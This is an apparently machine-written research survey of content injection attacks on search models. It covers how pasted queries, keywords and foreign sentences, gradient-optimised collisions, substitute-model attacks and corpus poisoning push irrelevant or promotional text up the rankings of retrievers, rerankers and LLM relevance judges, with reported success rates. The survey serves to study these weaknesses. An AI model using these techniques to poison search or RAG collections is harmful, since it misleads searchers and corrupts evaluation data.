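# Content injection attacks on neural retrievers, rerankers and LLM relevance judges

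## How search models score relevance, and what an attacker can change

A content injection attack adds text to a passage so that a search model ranks or grades the altered passage as relevant even though some or all of it is not. The attack targets the neural models that sort passages in web search and question answering. Their scores determine which passages a reader sees first. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a large language model (LLM) answers from retrieved passages, the scores also determine which passages the LLM receives. Anyone who can publish text that a search system will index can try the attack.

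Take an invented query, "how long do you boil an egg for a soft yolk", and three invented passages.

- The plain answer: "Lower the egg into boiling water and take it out after six minutes. The white will have set and the yolk will still run."
- The answer with the advert: the same two sentences, and after them "Marlow Tyres fits four winter tyres for the price of three until Sunday."
- The ferry passage: "How long do you boil an egg for a soft yolk. The harbour froze in January and the ferry did not sail again until March."

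A search model ranks passages by giving each one a relevance score, and how it computes that score depends on the kind of model.

### Retrievers

A retriever, in this report, is an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent family from Alibaba, with vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds an end marker after the last one and runs the whole sequence through the network. The vector is the network's internal state at the end marker. A query goes through the same network with a short task instruction in front of it, while a passage goes in without one.

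The usual measure of how well a passage fits a query is the cosine of the angle between their vectors q and d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a retriever gives the plain answer 0.82, the answer with the advert 0.74 and the ferry passage 0.55 (the figures, like the passages, are invented), and the highest-scoring other passage in the collection, an honest one on how to store eggs, gets 0.61. The answer with the advert then ranks second, above the egg-storage passage, and the ferry passage ranks below both. Whether 0.74 is a high enough score depends on how the other passages in the collection score.

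*Someone Hid It* (2026), a paper on attacks against LLM-based retrievers, notes that a search system computes the passage vectors beforehand and runs the model only once per query, on the query alone. This lets a retriever search millions of passages, but it is also a weakness, because the model has to compress each passage into one vector before any query arrives. That vector blends the tyre sentence with the cooking instructions, so the cosine cannot show that two thirds of the passage fit the query very well and one third does not fit at all.

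Training does little to help with this, at least in its standard form. The training data pair each query with a relevant passage and with several irrelevant ones, including "hard negatives", which look relevant and are not. For one query, the quantity that training pushes down is

loss = −log( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Z )

where s is the cosine, d⁺ the relevant passage and τ a constant that sets how sharply differences count. Z adds up the same exponential over the relevant passage, the hard negatives and other texts in the same training batch. The loss falls when the right passage moves closer to the query than its rivals. But the labels attach to whole passages. Unless someone deliberately puts good answers with a foreign sentence among the negatives, the model gets no signal that such a passage is worse than a clean one.

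### Rerankers

*Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes the common arrangement in working search systems. A first stage that needs relatively little computation fetches the top candidates from the whole collection, and a model that needs more computation, called the reranker, then reorders that short list. The first stage may be an embedding model or an older formula such as BM25, which scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

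A pointwise reranker takes in the query and one passage together, as a single text, and returns a single score. Zhang and colleagues put the task to their model as a question with two permitted answers, whether the passage meets the requirements of the query or not, and then compare how strongly the model leans towards "yes" and towards "no" as its next word:

score(q, d) = e^P(yes) / (e^P(yes) + e^P(no))

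P presumably stands for the model's logit for each word, the raw value before conversion into a probability. If P were itself a probability, between 0 and 1, no passage could score above about 0.73 or below about 0.27. Logits of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a score of 0.88. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) keeps the same yes-or-no scheme and extends it to images and video.

A reranker processes the query and the passage together. It could in principle detect that the ferry passage repeats the question and then goes on about a harbour, or that winter tyres have nothing to do with eggs, but whether it does so has to be tested by experiment. It still outputs a single score for the whole passage. Because the model must run once for every pair of query and passage, rerankers are applied to a hundred or a thousand candidates rather than the full collection.

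Other rerankers are pairwise, comparing two passages at a time to decide which is more relevant, or listwise, ordering a whole set of passages at once. Most of the evidence on plain content injection concerns pointwise rerankers. Tamber and Lin (2025) focus on them in *Illusions of Relevance*, the most systematic study of such attacks, because they are effective and need little compute.

### LLM relevance judges

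An LLM relevance judge is a general-purpose LLM prompted with a grading scale, one query and one passage, and instructed to grade the passage's relevance to the query. It grades each passage separately, so every passage in a collection could in principle get the top grade.

LLM judges are mainly used to grade passages for test collections, which researchers need to compare search systems. A test collection contains queries and passages already graded for relevance, and human grading is the most laborious part of making one. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, note that LLM grades cost far less and that the 2024 RAG track of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, already used an LLM to evaluate the search step. Developers can also train new rankers on these grades, so a judge's mistakes may pass into models that later serve real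 users. Vo, Tuong and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, describe the robustness of these judges to manipulation as still insufficiently understood.

Most of this research uses a relevance scale that human assessors first used in the passage task of TREC's Deep Learning track. Alaofi and colleagues copied the scale's wording into their basic prompt, which asks for a number without explanation, and Tamber and Lin reused that prompt.

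| Grade | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | The passage contains "the exact answer" and "is dedicated to the query" |
| 2 | Highly relevant | The passage gives some answer, but one "hidden amongst extraneous information" or not quite clear |
| 1 | Related | The passage "seems related to the query" without answering it |
| 0 | Irrelevant | The passage "has nothing to do with the query" |

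For measures that use binary relevance labels, the track counts grades 3 and 2 as relevant and grades 1 and 0 as not relevant (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track*).

The plain answer about the egg gets a 3. The ferry passage should get a 0 because, as Alaofi and colleagues argue, adding query terms to nonsense or non-relevant text does not make it relevant. One could argue for a 1, since a passage that opens with the question does in a sense "seem related", but it does not help the cook.

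The answer with the advert is difficult to grade. It states the exact answer openly, but only two of its three sentences are about eggs, so it is hard to call it dedicated to the query. It closely fits the definition of grade 2, which covers an answer accompanied by extraneous information. A judge that gives it a 2 has therefore followed its instructions, whereas a 3 would go against their wording. The scale also does not distinguish between kinds of extraneous information, so the passage would fit grade 2 equally well if a slur or a link to a fraudulent shop replaced the tyre sentence. The scale measures whether a passage answers a query, and the basic prompt includes no instruction to consider whether anyone should be shown the rest of the passage.

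### What the attacker knows and adds

Tamber and Lin assume an adversary who wants to use search to spread arbitrary content unrelated to the query. The adversary adds a passage to the collection but does not change anyone else's passages. The attack is black-box, meaning the adversary has no access to the model's weights or its gradients (which measure how a small change in the input would change the score). The attack's three forms differ in what the adversary has to know.

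Sentence injection adds arbitrary sentences to a passage that is relevant to the query, as in the answer with the advert. The attacker needs a passage that already ranks well for people's queries, which anyone can find with a public search engine, but does not need to know the exact wording of those queries. For most of their tests, Tamber and Lin used the passage that the target model ranked or scored highest. This assumes that the attacker can identify that passage, which is more plausible for a search engine than for a judge, whose grades outsiders seldom see. In further tests, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a relevant passage from the query alone, which requires no knowledge of how the target ranks or scores passages.

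Query injection adds the full query to a passage that is not relevant to it, as in the ferry passage. The adversary has to know or guess the exact wording of the query, and in the laboratory tests they are given it. They can fill the rest of the passage with their own material, whereas in sentence injection they have to place their message inside a passage that answers the query.

Keyword injection adds only the query's content words, without stopwords such as "how", "do" and "an". For the egg query, that leaves "long boil egg soft yolk". The attacker needs to know only the key terms, so one passage might work for several wordings of the same question. Alaofi and colleagues tested a related attack that scattered all the query's words, including stopwords, at separate random places in the passage.

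Tamber and Lin inserted the query or the keywords into two kinds of text. A random passage is a real passage drawn at random from the corpus, like the one about the ferry. A scrambled passage is a string of randomly drawn words with no meaning. Scrambled passages make a clean test because nobody can claim that one happens to be slightly relevant, although no advertiser would want to promote them.

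An attacker can also choose where to put the added text and how much to add. Tamber and Lin inserted it at the start, at the end or between two random neighbouring words in the middle. They used the query or its keywords one to three times, and added one or two sentences to relevant passages. Added text makes up a larger share of a shorter passage. Passages in their main collection average 58 words and 3.5 sentences, so one extra sentence makes up more than a fifth of the result. In a collection of scientific abstracts with nine sentences each, it would be about a tenth.

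Adding the query to a passage that is already on topic should be treated separately from adding it to an unrelated one. If a shop's page about egg timers ranks fifth for the egg query and the owner pastes the query at the top to reach first place, that is ordinary black-hat search engine optimisation, which means manipulating rankings against a search engine's rules. The searcher gets a somewhat worse page, but it is still about eggs. Tamber and Lin also tested this case, starting from passages at rank five or with a relevance grade of 2, and the attack succeeded far more often than the same insertion into a random passage. A success rate for query injection is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how relevant the original passage was.

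The other related attack needs gradients. With access to the model, an attacker can compute which token replacement would raise the similarity score most, make it, and repeat until the passage ranks high enough. The resulting text is often unnatural. Attackers without access can run the same procedure on a substitute model and hope that the result also works on the target. *Someone Hid It* assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the target retriever, cannot query it, and prepares the added tokens on a substitute model. Sentence, query and keyword injection involve no optimisation. A person can carry them out by copying and pasting, and when the host is a real passage, the result is mostly ordinary prose, so a filter for improbable text has less to detect.

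Prompt injection is a separate mechanism in which the added text acts as an instruction to an LLM instead of material for it to assess. An attacker can combine it with any of the others.

### Test collections and measures of success

Most of the experiments use MS MARCO, which *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes as a large dataset of real web queries and web text from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Its passage collection holds 8,841,823 passages. The TREC Deep Learning passage tasks provide a small set of test queries for that collection, 43 from 2019 and 54 from 2020, with thorough human grading. BEIR combines retrieval datasets from other fields. Tamber and Lin used six of them, which cover finance, scientific claims, COVID-19, nutrition and medicine, encyclopedia entries and climate claims.

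The BEIR datasets differ from MS MARCO in ways that affect how hard an attack is. In the datasets on scientific and climate claims, a query is a full statement rather than a question or a few search terms, so pasting it into a passage adds a sentence that can look like ordinary content. Some of the collections are also tiny, so an attack passage competes with far fewer others. NFCorpus (nutrition) has 3,633 passages and SciFact (science) has 5,183, compared with 8.8 million in MS MARCO.

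Tamber and Lin measure an attack's success against retrievers and rerankers with R@1, the share of attack passages that rank first, and R@5, the share that rank in the top five. Elsewhere in search research, R@5 usually means recall, the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top five. For judges, they report S@3, the share of attack passages graded 3, and S@2+, the share graded at least 2.

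Suppose an attacker makes ten passages and a retriever places them at ranks 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 9, 30, 212, 4,000 and 90,000. Two of the ten rank first, so R@1 is 20%. Five rank in the top five, so R@5 is 50%. A judge then gives the same passages the grades 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Three get a 3, so S@3 is 30%, and seven get at least a 2, so S@2+ is 70%.

The same percentage can mean different things for a retriever and a reranker. A retriever ranks the attack passage against the entire corpus. For a reranker, Tamber and Lin compare the attack passage with the hundred passages that BM25 retrieved for the query, which assumes that the attack passage would also have made BM25's top hundred. That assumption is reasonable for the ferry passage, which contains every word of the query, but perhaps slightly less so for an answer that uses other words.

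R@1 is also an especially strict test of sentence injection. When the host is a copy of the top-ranked passage, the clean original is still in the corpus, so the copy can rank first only if the injected sentence raises its score. In the egg example, the answer with the advert would have to outscore the plain answer. R@5 requires only that the sentence not lower the score much. For judges, S@2+ counts a grade of 2 as a success for the attacker, but the wording of the scale arguably allows that grade under sentence injection, so S@3 is better evidence of a mistake. For query and keyword injection, the right grade is 0, so a success on either measure is a clear error.

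The two TREC sets have only 97 judged queries between them. Tamber and Lin made five attack passages per query for each condition, so each percentage is based on 485 passages. One passage changes the rate by about 0.2 points, so rates of 0.2% and 0.4% amount to one and two passages. The five passages that target the same query are also not independent trials, because all five may succeed if few other passages in the corpus score well for that query.

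## Before 2025: from keyword stuffing to attacks on neural rankers

People manipulated search rankings long before search engines used neural networks. The usual method was keyword stuffing, in which page owners repeated the words that searchers were likely to type. Their pages ranked higher because the engine counted words. Query and keyword injection are similar techniques. Tamber and Lin give this history as one reason for their experiments, since stronger modern models may still be vulnerable to the old techniques.

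### Engines that counted words

The BM25 formula shows why stuffing paid and why the gain had a limit. BM25 goes through the query word by word. For each word it multiplies a weight for rarity by a factor for how often the word occurs in the passage, and it adds up the results. In a passage of average length, the factor is

factor = tf · (k₁ + 1) / (tf + k₁)

where tf is the number of occurrences and k₁ is a constant, often set to 1.2. One occurrence gives 2.2 / 2.2 = 1.00. Three give 6.6 / 4.2 = 1.57, and ten give 22 / 11.2 = 1.96. The factor never reaches 2.2, however often the word occurs.

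A spammer who used a word three times instead of once therefore raised that word's contribution to the score by 57%, which could be enough to overtake an honest page. Each copy added less than the one before, with the second occurrence adding 0.38 to the factor and the tenth only 0.02. A formula that multiplied by the count would have rewarded every copy equally. BM25 also lowers the factor in passages that are longer than average, but this has little effect on keyword stuffing. With the length setting at its common value of 0.75, adding nine copies of a word to a 58-word passage lowers the factor for ten occurrences from 1.96 to 1.94.

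Because the limit applies to each word separately, covering the whole query raises the score more than repeating one word. Suppose the five content words of the egg query all have a rarity weight of 1. A passage of average length then scores 1.96 if it contains "egg" ten times and none of the other words, 5.00 if it contains each of the five words once, and 7.86 if it contains each three times, out of a possible 11. The ferry passage covers its query by opening with the question. BM25 cannot distinguish it from an answer, since both contain the right words.

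Tamber and Lin cite two works on this period: Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's 2005 taxonomy of web spam and Castillo and Davison's 2011 survey. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the techniques into term spamming and link spamming. Term spamming alters the text of a page, including its title and its meta tags (descriptive fields in the page's code). Spammers repeated query words and stitched together sentences from pages that already ranked well. Link spamming creates links between pages to make some of them look important.

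Link spamming was worthwhile because search engines had begun to use links as a signal. A page's author has less control over who links to the page than over its text. Engines also added spam filters that examined both text and link patterns, which made keyword stuffing riskier but not useless. Each spam page that got through worsened the results and, as Wu and colleagues point out, enlarged the index, which increased the computation needed for every query.

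### Changing one word

The first neural rankers compared words through vectors, so "car" in a query could match "automobile" in a passage. In *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) measured how much the output of three such rankers, DRMM, DUET and KNRM, shifted when a program replaced one to five words of a document. The program needed the ranker's score for a query and a document, but no access to the model's internals. It started with a random set of possible changes, combined them into new ones, kept those that lowered the score most, and repeated the process.

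The attack targeted relevant documents ranked in the top five of a list of 50. Its strongest version moved all of them down at least one place by replacing a single word in each. On MS MARCO, it moved 87% down five or more places with the DUET ranker and 89% with KNRM, but only 11% with DRMM. Replacing a random word with its nearest neighbour in meaning also moved at least half of the documents down at least one place, but almost never five or more.

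This attack pushes relevant documents down, so it would help someone promote a page only if they could edit their competitors' pages. It matters for content injection because it shows how loosely these models' scores followed word counts. In one example, the program put the query word "wind" into a passage about wind power and the passage fell twelve places, whereas in BM25, replacing a non-query word with a query word always raises the score. Raval and Verma also say in a footnote that non-relevant documents are easy to perturb by adding noisy text, but they give no figures.

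### Semantic collisions and gradient-guided replacement

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) instead raised irrelevant documents in the rankings. They generated "collisions", texts that are unrelated to a query but score as similar to it. Their white-box attack required full access to the model, including its weights.

For search, Song and colleagues attacked Birch, a reranker for newspaper articles. Birch takes 1,000 articles from a word-based first stage and scores their sentences one at a time with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It then combines the sentence scores with the article's BM25 score. For 50 topics, they took articles that Birch had ranked between 900th and 1,000th and inserted one collision into each. They barred the program from using the query's words (apart from stopwords) or hundreds of words close to them in meaning.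 Even so, 49.9% of the articles reached the top ten and 86.7% reached the top 100.

The method behind this and several later attacks is gradient-guided replacement. Inside the model, each word is a vector. The gradient g of the score with respect to that vector gives the direction in which a small shift would raise the score fastest. If a program replaces a word whose vector is e_old with one whose vector is e_new, the score changes by roughly

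Δscore ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

As an invented example with two-number vectors, suppose g is (0.5, −0.2) and the old word's vector is (1, 0). Replacing that word with one at (3, 1) gives an estimated change in the score of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, while a word at (0, −1) gives −0.3. The program makes this estimate for every word in the vocabulary at every position. Because the estimate is reliable only for small changes to the vector, the program then runs the model on the candidates with the highest estimates and keeps the best. It starts from filler, such as one common word repeated, and continues until the score stops rising.

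Song and colleagues refined the procedure. In their version, each position starts as a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. The gradient adjusts the weights, and a search then turns the mixture into actual words. The refinement made a large difference, since the simple procedure brought no articles into the top ten.

The output reads like a list of words drawn from a hat. The procedure picks each word for its effect on the score, and words that raise a score together seldom form a sentence. A filter that measures how improbable a text is can remove most of it. To get round such filters, Song and colleagues added fluency to the quantity that the program maximises:

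(1 − β) · similarity + β · log P(text)

P is the probability a language model assigns to the text, and β sets the weight given to fluency. The most natural-looking collisions brought 12.3% of the articles into the top ten, about a quarter of the rate for the nonsensical ones.

Birch was probably an easy target because it scores sentences separately, so one sentence with a very high score can lift a long article. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) later tried the same kind of text on a reranker that reads a whole passage at once. The strongest collisions, generated with full access to that model, brought only 0.2% of the passages into the top 20 and 13.4% into the top 100. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference in scoring explains the weaker results.

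### What happened when someone simply added a sentence

*ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), a diagnostic study, provides the most direct early evidence on plain insertion. It made controlled changes to passages from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning task and compared a model's scores for the changed and original passages. A pair counted as +1 if the changed passage scored higher by more than the typical gap between neighbours in the model's own top ten, −1 if it scored lower by more than that gap, and 0 otherwise. The reported figure is the average over all pairs, so +0.27 means that the share of pairs scored +1 exceeded the share scored −1 by 27 percentage points. It does not measure how many places a passage would have gained in the ranking.

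The table gives results for passages that human assessors graded 2 or 3. BERT and T5 are rerankers built on the language models of those names. EPIC is a faster model, also built on BERT, that encodes the query and the passage separately.

| Change to a relevant passage | BM25 | BERT | T5 | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole passage with the query | +0.99 | +0.96 | +0.27 | +0.08 |
| Add four machine-written queries at the end | +0.34 | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.63 | −0.15 (not significant) |
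| Add a sentence from a non-relevant document at the end | −0.18 | +0.13 | +0.27 | +0.34 |

In the first row, the BERT reranker scored the bare question above a passage that answered it in almost every pair. T5 did so much less consistently, and EPIC's scores clearly rose about as often as they clearly fell. Repeating a question doesn't help the person who asked it, although an exact match may help someone who searches for a website by name.

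The machine-written queries were guesses at what someone might ask about the passage. Adding them raised the BM25 score but, in most pairs, lowered the T5 score. This suggests that an attacker needs to come fairly close to the wording of the real query to raise a passage's T5 score.

The third row is relevant to sentence injection. Adding a sentence from a non-relevant document lowered the BM25 scores of relevant passages, mostly because it added length without adding query words. All three neural models raised the passages' scores more often than they lowered them. MacAvaney and colleagues found in separate tests that length had only small effects, so the added words themselves probably mattered. They warned that publishers might be able to raise their rankings just by adding non-relevant content at the end of a page.

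Tamber and Lin do not accept this as evidence about arbitrary content. The added sentences came from text that a system had retrieved for the query and assessors had rejected, so they were still related to the query. A rejected passage about boiling duck eggs is very different from an advert for winter tyres. The objection is strong, but the result still holds for loosely related text. In 2020, three neural models often gave a good passage a better score when a loosely related sentence was added to the end.

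### Three attacks through a substitute model

An outsider cannot compute gradients on a commercial search engine. Three attacks from 2022 and 2023 avoided this problem by training a substitute model to imitate the target. PRADA replaces words in the text, PAT adds a few words to the start, and IDEM adds a sentence.

#### PRADA: synonyms

Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the order of the results. They sent many queries to the target, a BERT reranker, and labelled the first result of each list as relevant and the others as not relevant. They used these labels to train a substitute BERT model, whose gradients showed which words of a page mattered most to the ranking. The attack then tried replacing each of those words with a synonym, checked the page's new rank on the target, and kept the change only if the page had moved up. It therefore needs repeated access to the target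 even after the substitute is trained.

The test covered 200 queries and nine target texts for each, taken from ranks 11 to 100. In full web documents, which averaged 1,129 words, PRADA changed 4.0% of the words, and 96.7% of the documents rose in rank. In passages, it changed 7.8% of the words, and 91.4% of the passages rose. A rise of even one place counted, so these percentages don't show how many texts came near the top.

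Wu and colleagues also tested keyword stuffing by overwriting a run of words in each text with query words, 50 words in a document and 20 in a passage. This raised the ranking of 93.1% of the documents and 99.5% of the passages, so stuffing outperformed PRADA on the shorter texts. But PRADA's changes were harder to detect. Human labellers judged 85% of its documents to be unaltered, compared with 88% of the documents that really were unaltered and 6% of the stuffed ones. An existing spam detector caught between 81% and 99% of the stuffed documents, depending on how strict its setting was, and between 7% and 19% of PRADA's.

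#### PAT: a few words in front

Liu and colleagues chose harder targets. For each of 100 queries, they took the five passages that a reranker had placed last among 1,000 candidates. Their attack, PAT, also needs only ranked lists. It trains a substitute model on pairs of passages in which the model under attack ranked one above the other, so it needs no relevance grades. It then uses the substitute's gradients to choose six words to put in front of the passage. Two further terms in the calculation favor fluent wording and words that BERT rates as a likely continuation of the passage, even though they come before it.

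They tested the results on two rerankers, BERT-Large and the much smaller MiniLM. The table shows the share of the 500 bottom passages that reached the top 20 and the top 100. For each PAT figure, the substitute model imitated the reranker being tested.

| Text added in front | BERT-Large, top 20 | BERT-Large, top 100 | MiniLM, top 20 | MiniLM, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 7.2% | 21.6% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
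| PAT without the two camouflage terms | 25.2% | 40.0% | 17.2% | 33.4% |
| The query itself | 74.0% | 91.2% | 68.4% | 89.8% |

*Order-Disorder* claims in its introduction that the attack raised the rank of nearly 98% of the passages and brought nearly 40% into the top 100. Those figures match only the versions that omit some or all of the measures meant to hide the attack. The complete method brought between 15% and 22% into the top 100.

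In one published example, the query asks about a volcano's eruptions. The target passage is about the cost of the French and Indian War, and the reranker originally placed it 998th. A four-word trigger raised it to 65th. One of the four words was an invented near-copy of the volcano's name as spelled in the query. A version without the fluency term raised the passage to 6th. The model presumably responded to the fragments shared by the real and invented names.

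The query itself was by far the most effective text in the comparison, and using it requires no substitute model or gradients. It moved about 70% of the worst candidates into the top 20. The MiniLM figures for the query itself exactly match those reported elsewhere in the paper for a different model, so one set may be a copying error, but the BERT-Large figures do not have this problem. Liu and colleagues treated the pasted query as a baseline and set it aside because it was conspicuous. Three annotators judged only 10% of the passages with a pasted query to look normal, compared with 70% of PAT's. At one intermediate setting, a spam detector flagged 80% of the pasted-query passages and 14% of PAT's. Liu and colleagues also expected query insertion to work less well on real search engines, whose models learn from large query logs, but they did not test this.

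A careful reader's ability to spot these attacks offers limited protection. By the time a person notices that a passage starts with an odd repetition of the question, the search engine has already shown it to them. In RAG, there may be no human reader at all.

#### IDEM: a connecting sentence

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, left the target text as it was and added a sentence that links it to the query. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, which presents a later attack called CRAFT, explain that IDEM has BART, a language model that can write text, produce these connection sentences. The attacker then merges one into the document, balancing how naturally it fits against how much it helps. For the egg query and the ferry passage, such a sentence might say that a soft yolk was the usual breakfast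 on the harbour ferry. (The example is invented.)

Chen and colleagues divided their target documents into an easier and a harder group. With the default prompt and the smaller of two settings, 77.9% of the easier documents and 41.4% of the harder ones reached the top ten, and the harder ones rose by 876 places on average. The larger setting raised the shares to 87.4% and 54.3%. Results depended a good deal on the opening of the language model's prompt. With the least successful of four openings, the shares at the smaller setting fell to 60.9% and 20.0%.

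These results, from text that a language model had written to be fluent, were much better than PAT's, although the targets and models may have differed. A connecting sentence can mention the subject of the query openly, whereas PAT can add only six words. Fluent text therefore did not have to lose as much rank as it had in the work of Song and colleagues. All three attacks still depended on how well the substitute imitated the target. When Liu and colleagues used triggers from a substitute for BERT-Large against MiniLM, the share in the top 100 dropped from 15.2% to 6.0%.

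### Poisoning the collection of a retriever

Attackers who target a retriever need a passage that ranks highly against the entire collection. Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 how to achieve this with corpus poisoning, which means adding attacker-written passages to the collection. Tamber and Lin describe the attack as white-box, using gradient-guided replacement to move a passage's vector as close as possible to the query's vector.

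A single passage can serve many queries. The average similarity of a passage vector d to n query vectors is

(1/n) · (q₁·d + q₂·d + … + qₙ·d) = d · q̄

where q̄ is the average of the query vectors. Optimising a passage for a whole group of queries therefore amounts to moving it towards one point, the centre of the group. If the queries are close together, a passage near the centre is close to all of them. Zhong and colleagues grouped queries into clusters and wrote passages for each cluster. According to Bigdeli and colleagues, a small number of such passages was enough to mislead retrievers, both on queries like those used to build the attack and on queries from other fields.

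Two later findings limit how far this generalises. Li and colleagues, who made the method more efficient, found that the passages transferred poorly from one retriever to another, according to Bigdeli and colleagues. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), which introduced a stronger gradient attack, found that Contriever, a retriever common in earlier experiments, is unusually easy to attack and so unrepresentative of other models. It also criticises the earlier focus on retrievers that compare vectors by their dot product. Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product depends on the length of a vector as well as its direction, so a passage may be able to score well just by having a long vector.

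Like other gradient-guided text, the passages read unnaturally and were comparatively easy to detect. An advertiser could attach a readable message to such a string, but the string would still look like an error on the page.

### Words from the prompt and adverts in the text

Two studies by Parry and colleagues in 2024 moved towards attacks that a person could carry out by hand. Tamber and Lin summarise both.

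The first study exploited the fixed input format that some rerankers use. MacAvaney and colleagues describe the format for MonoT5, a widely used reranker built on T5, as having three labels, one before the query, one before the document and one to prompt a verdict on relevance. The score depends on how likely the model is to continue with "true" or "false". The passage is inserted as plain text, with no firm border between it and the labels. Parry and colleagues manipulated the scores of rerankers that use such formats by inserting words into passages that resembled the labels or a positive verdict.

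This attack requires some knowledge of the reranker's input template, but an openly published reranker's template is public and the same for every query, so the attacker does not have to guess what people will search for. The weakness is specific to models with such a template, since an embedding model that encodes only the passage has no equivalent labels to imitate. The attack resembles prompt injection because the added words imitate the model's own instructions, but they work as cues and contain no command.

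The second study inserted promotional text into passages, which lowered their rank. The drop was smaller when the text appeared near the end of a passage than near the beginning. Parry and colleagues also had an LLM rewrite the promotion to fit its surroundings, which reduced the drop further. The rewritten text often did this through superficial connections with the original passage, and in the process it diluted the advertiser's message.

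The result may not contradict ABNIRML, where added sentences more often raised the score of relevant passages than lowered it, because the studies added different kinds of text. ABNIRML's sentences were probably close to the subject of the query, while an advert usually is not. If Tamber and Lin's objection to ABNIRML is right, we would expect this pattern.

Other work also found that position matters. Liu and colleagues inserted the query at different places in passages and ranked them with MiniLM. With the query at the front, 81.8% of the passages reached the cut-off (which the paper gives as rank 100 in one place and rank 50 in another), compared with 64.8% with the query in the middle and 61.8% with it at the end. PAT's own triggers, however, worked slightly better at the end than at the front. Bigdeli and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues' attack on BERT rankers also showed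 sensitivity to the beginning of a document. A model that gives extra weight to the opening words would produce both the larger gain from a query at the front and the larger loss from an advert there. An attacker who follows these findings would put query words first and the advert last.

### What remained untested

By the end of 2024, researchers had shown that synonyms, short triggers, connecting sentences and strings of optimised nonsense could move text far up the rankings. It was still unclear whether plain insertion could take wholly arbitrary text to the top. Tamber and Lin say that neither ABNIRML nor the study of promotional text covered that risk.

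Their claim needs some qualification for query injection, since the baseline in *Order-Disorder* comes close to testing it. A pasted query took most of the bottom candidates into the top 20 of two rerankers. However, those passages were not arbitrary, because they came from the thousand that BM25 had found for the query. Most would have shared at least a word with it, as the passage about the French and Indian War shared "eruption" with the question about the volcano. Liu and colleagues also did not test retrievers or report how many passages reached first place. Tamber and Lin mention that some attacks on RAG systems in 2024 also put the query in front of a crafted passage, but the aim was to make an LLM give a wrong or manipulated answer. Alaofi and colleagues inserted query words into random passages the same year, but to test LLM judges.

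By contrast, the little evidence on retrievers suggested that keyword repetition did not work. *Phantom* (2024), a paper on attacks against RAG systems, included a simple test of hand-made passages that repeated one trigger word and then continued with unrelated text. None of these passages reached the top five for any of the three trigger words tested. *Phantom* concludes that a well-trained retriever responds to the overall meaning of a query, so repeating one word from it is not enough. But one word leaves out most of the query, and pasting in the whole query, or its five content words, might well give a different result.

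Even less was known about sentence injection. No study had taken the best passage for a query, added a random sentence on an unrelated subject and checked whether the altered passage still ranked in the top five in a collection of millions. Parry and colleagues had found that promotional text lowers a passage's rank, but a passage that starts in first place may still stay on the first page after losing some of its score.

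## 2025: plain insertion takes arbitrary text to the top of retrievers and rerankers

Tamber and Lin ran that test in *Illusions of Relevance*, released in January 2025 and revised in December. They added one random sentence to the end of a model's top-ranked passage, and the altered copy reached the top five in 54% to 84% of cases, depending on the retriever. The range was 88% to 97% for rerankers, which sorted only about a hundred candidates.

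They also pasted queries into unrelated passages. One copy of the query usually failed to move a random passage into a retriever's top five. Three copies succeeded in 34% to 47% of cases, with the passage competing against a collection of 8.8 million. LLM judges almost never gave such passages a high grade.

### The models and the attack passages

All five retrievers started from BERT. BGE-large used the larger version, while BGE-base, Snowflake's Arctic-base and two versions of E5 used the smaller one. E5-unsup learned to match texts without relevance labels, and E5-sup was trained further on labelled data. Among the rerankers, MiniLM is the smallest, with 33 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). MonoT5-base has 220 million and MonoT5-large has 770 million. RankT5-base starts from the same language model as MonoT5-base but uses a different training method.

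Tamber and Lin gave the scrambled passages the same word counts as the random ones. For sentence injection, they drew new sentences from the MS MARCO collection for each of the five attack passages per query. They accepted a sentence only if it had at least five words, a verb, a noun and three non-stopwords, which should exclude most stray web page text. A random passage had to contain at least one such sentence, and 8.4 million passages did.

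The success rates come from attack texts chosen without regard to their effect on the rankings, so an attacker who could see the rankings and try several sentences would probably exceed the averages.

### More copies, more sentences

The table gives R@1 / R@5 in per cent, with the added text always at the start of the passage.

| Model | Query once, random passage | Query three times, random passage | Query once, scrambled passage | Query three times, scrambled passage | One foreign sentence | Two foreign sentences |
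|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 0.4 / 1.6 | 17.5 / 42.9 | 2.3 / 9.5 | 43.5 / 74.6 | 2.5 / 34.2 | 0.8 / 16.1 |
| BGE-large | 0.0 / 1.4 | 12.0 / 34.0 | 3.5 / 18.6 | 38.6 / 73.4 | 8.7 / 56.3 | 3.5 / 34.6 |
| E5-sup | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.4 / 46.8 | 0.4 / 5.6 | 22.7 / 53.4 | 9.9 / 66.4 | 3.1 / 39.2 |
| E5-unsup | 6.8 / 18.4 | 14.6 / 37.5 | 20.4 / 43.1 | 47.8 / 72.2 | 3.5 / 33.2 | 2.7 / 21.9 |
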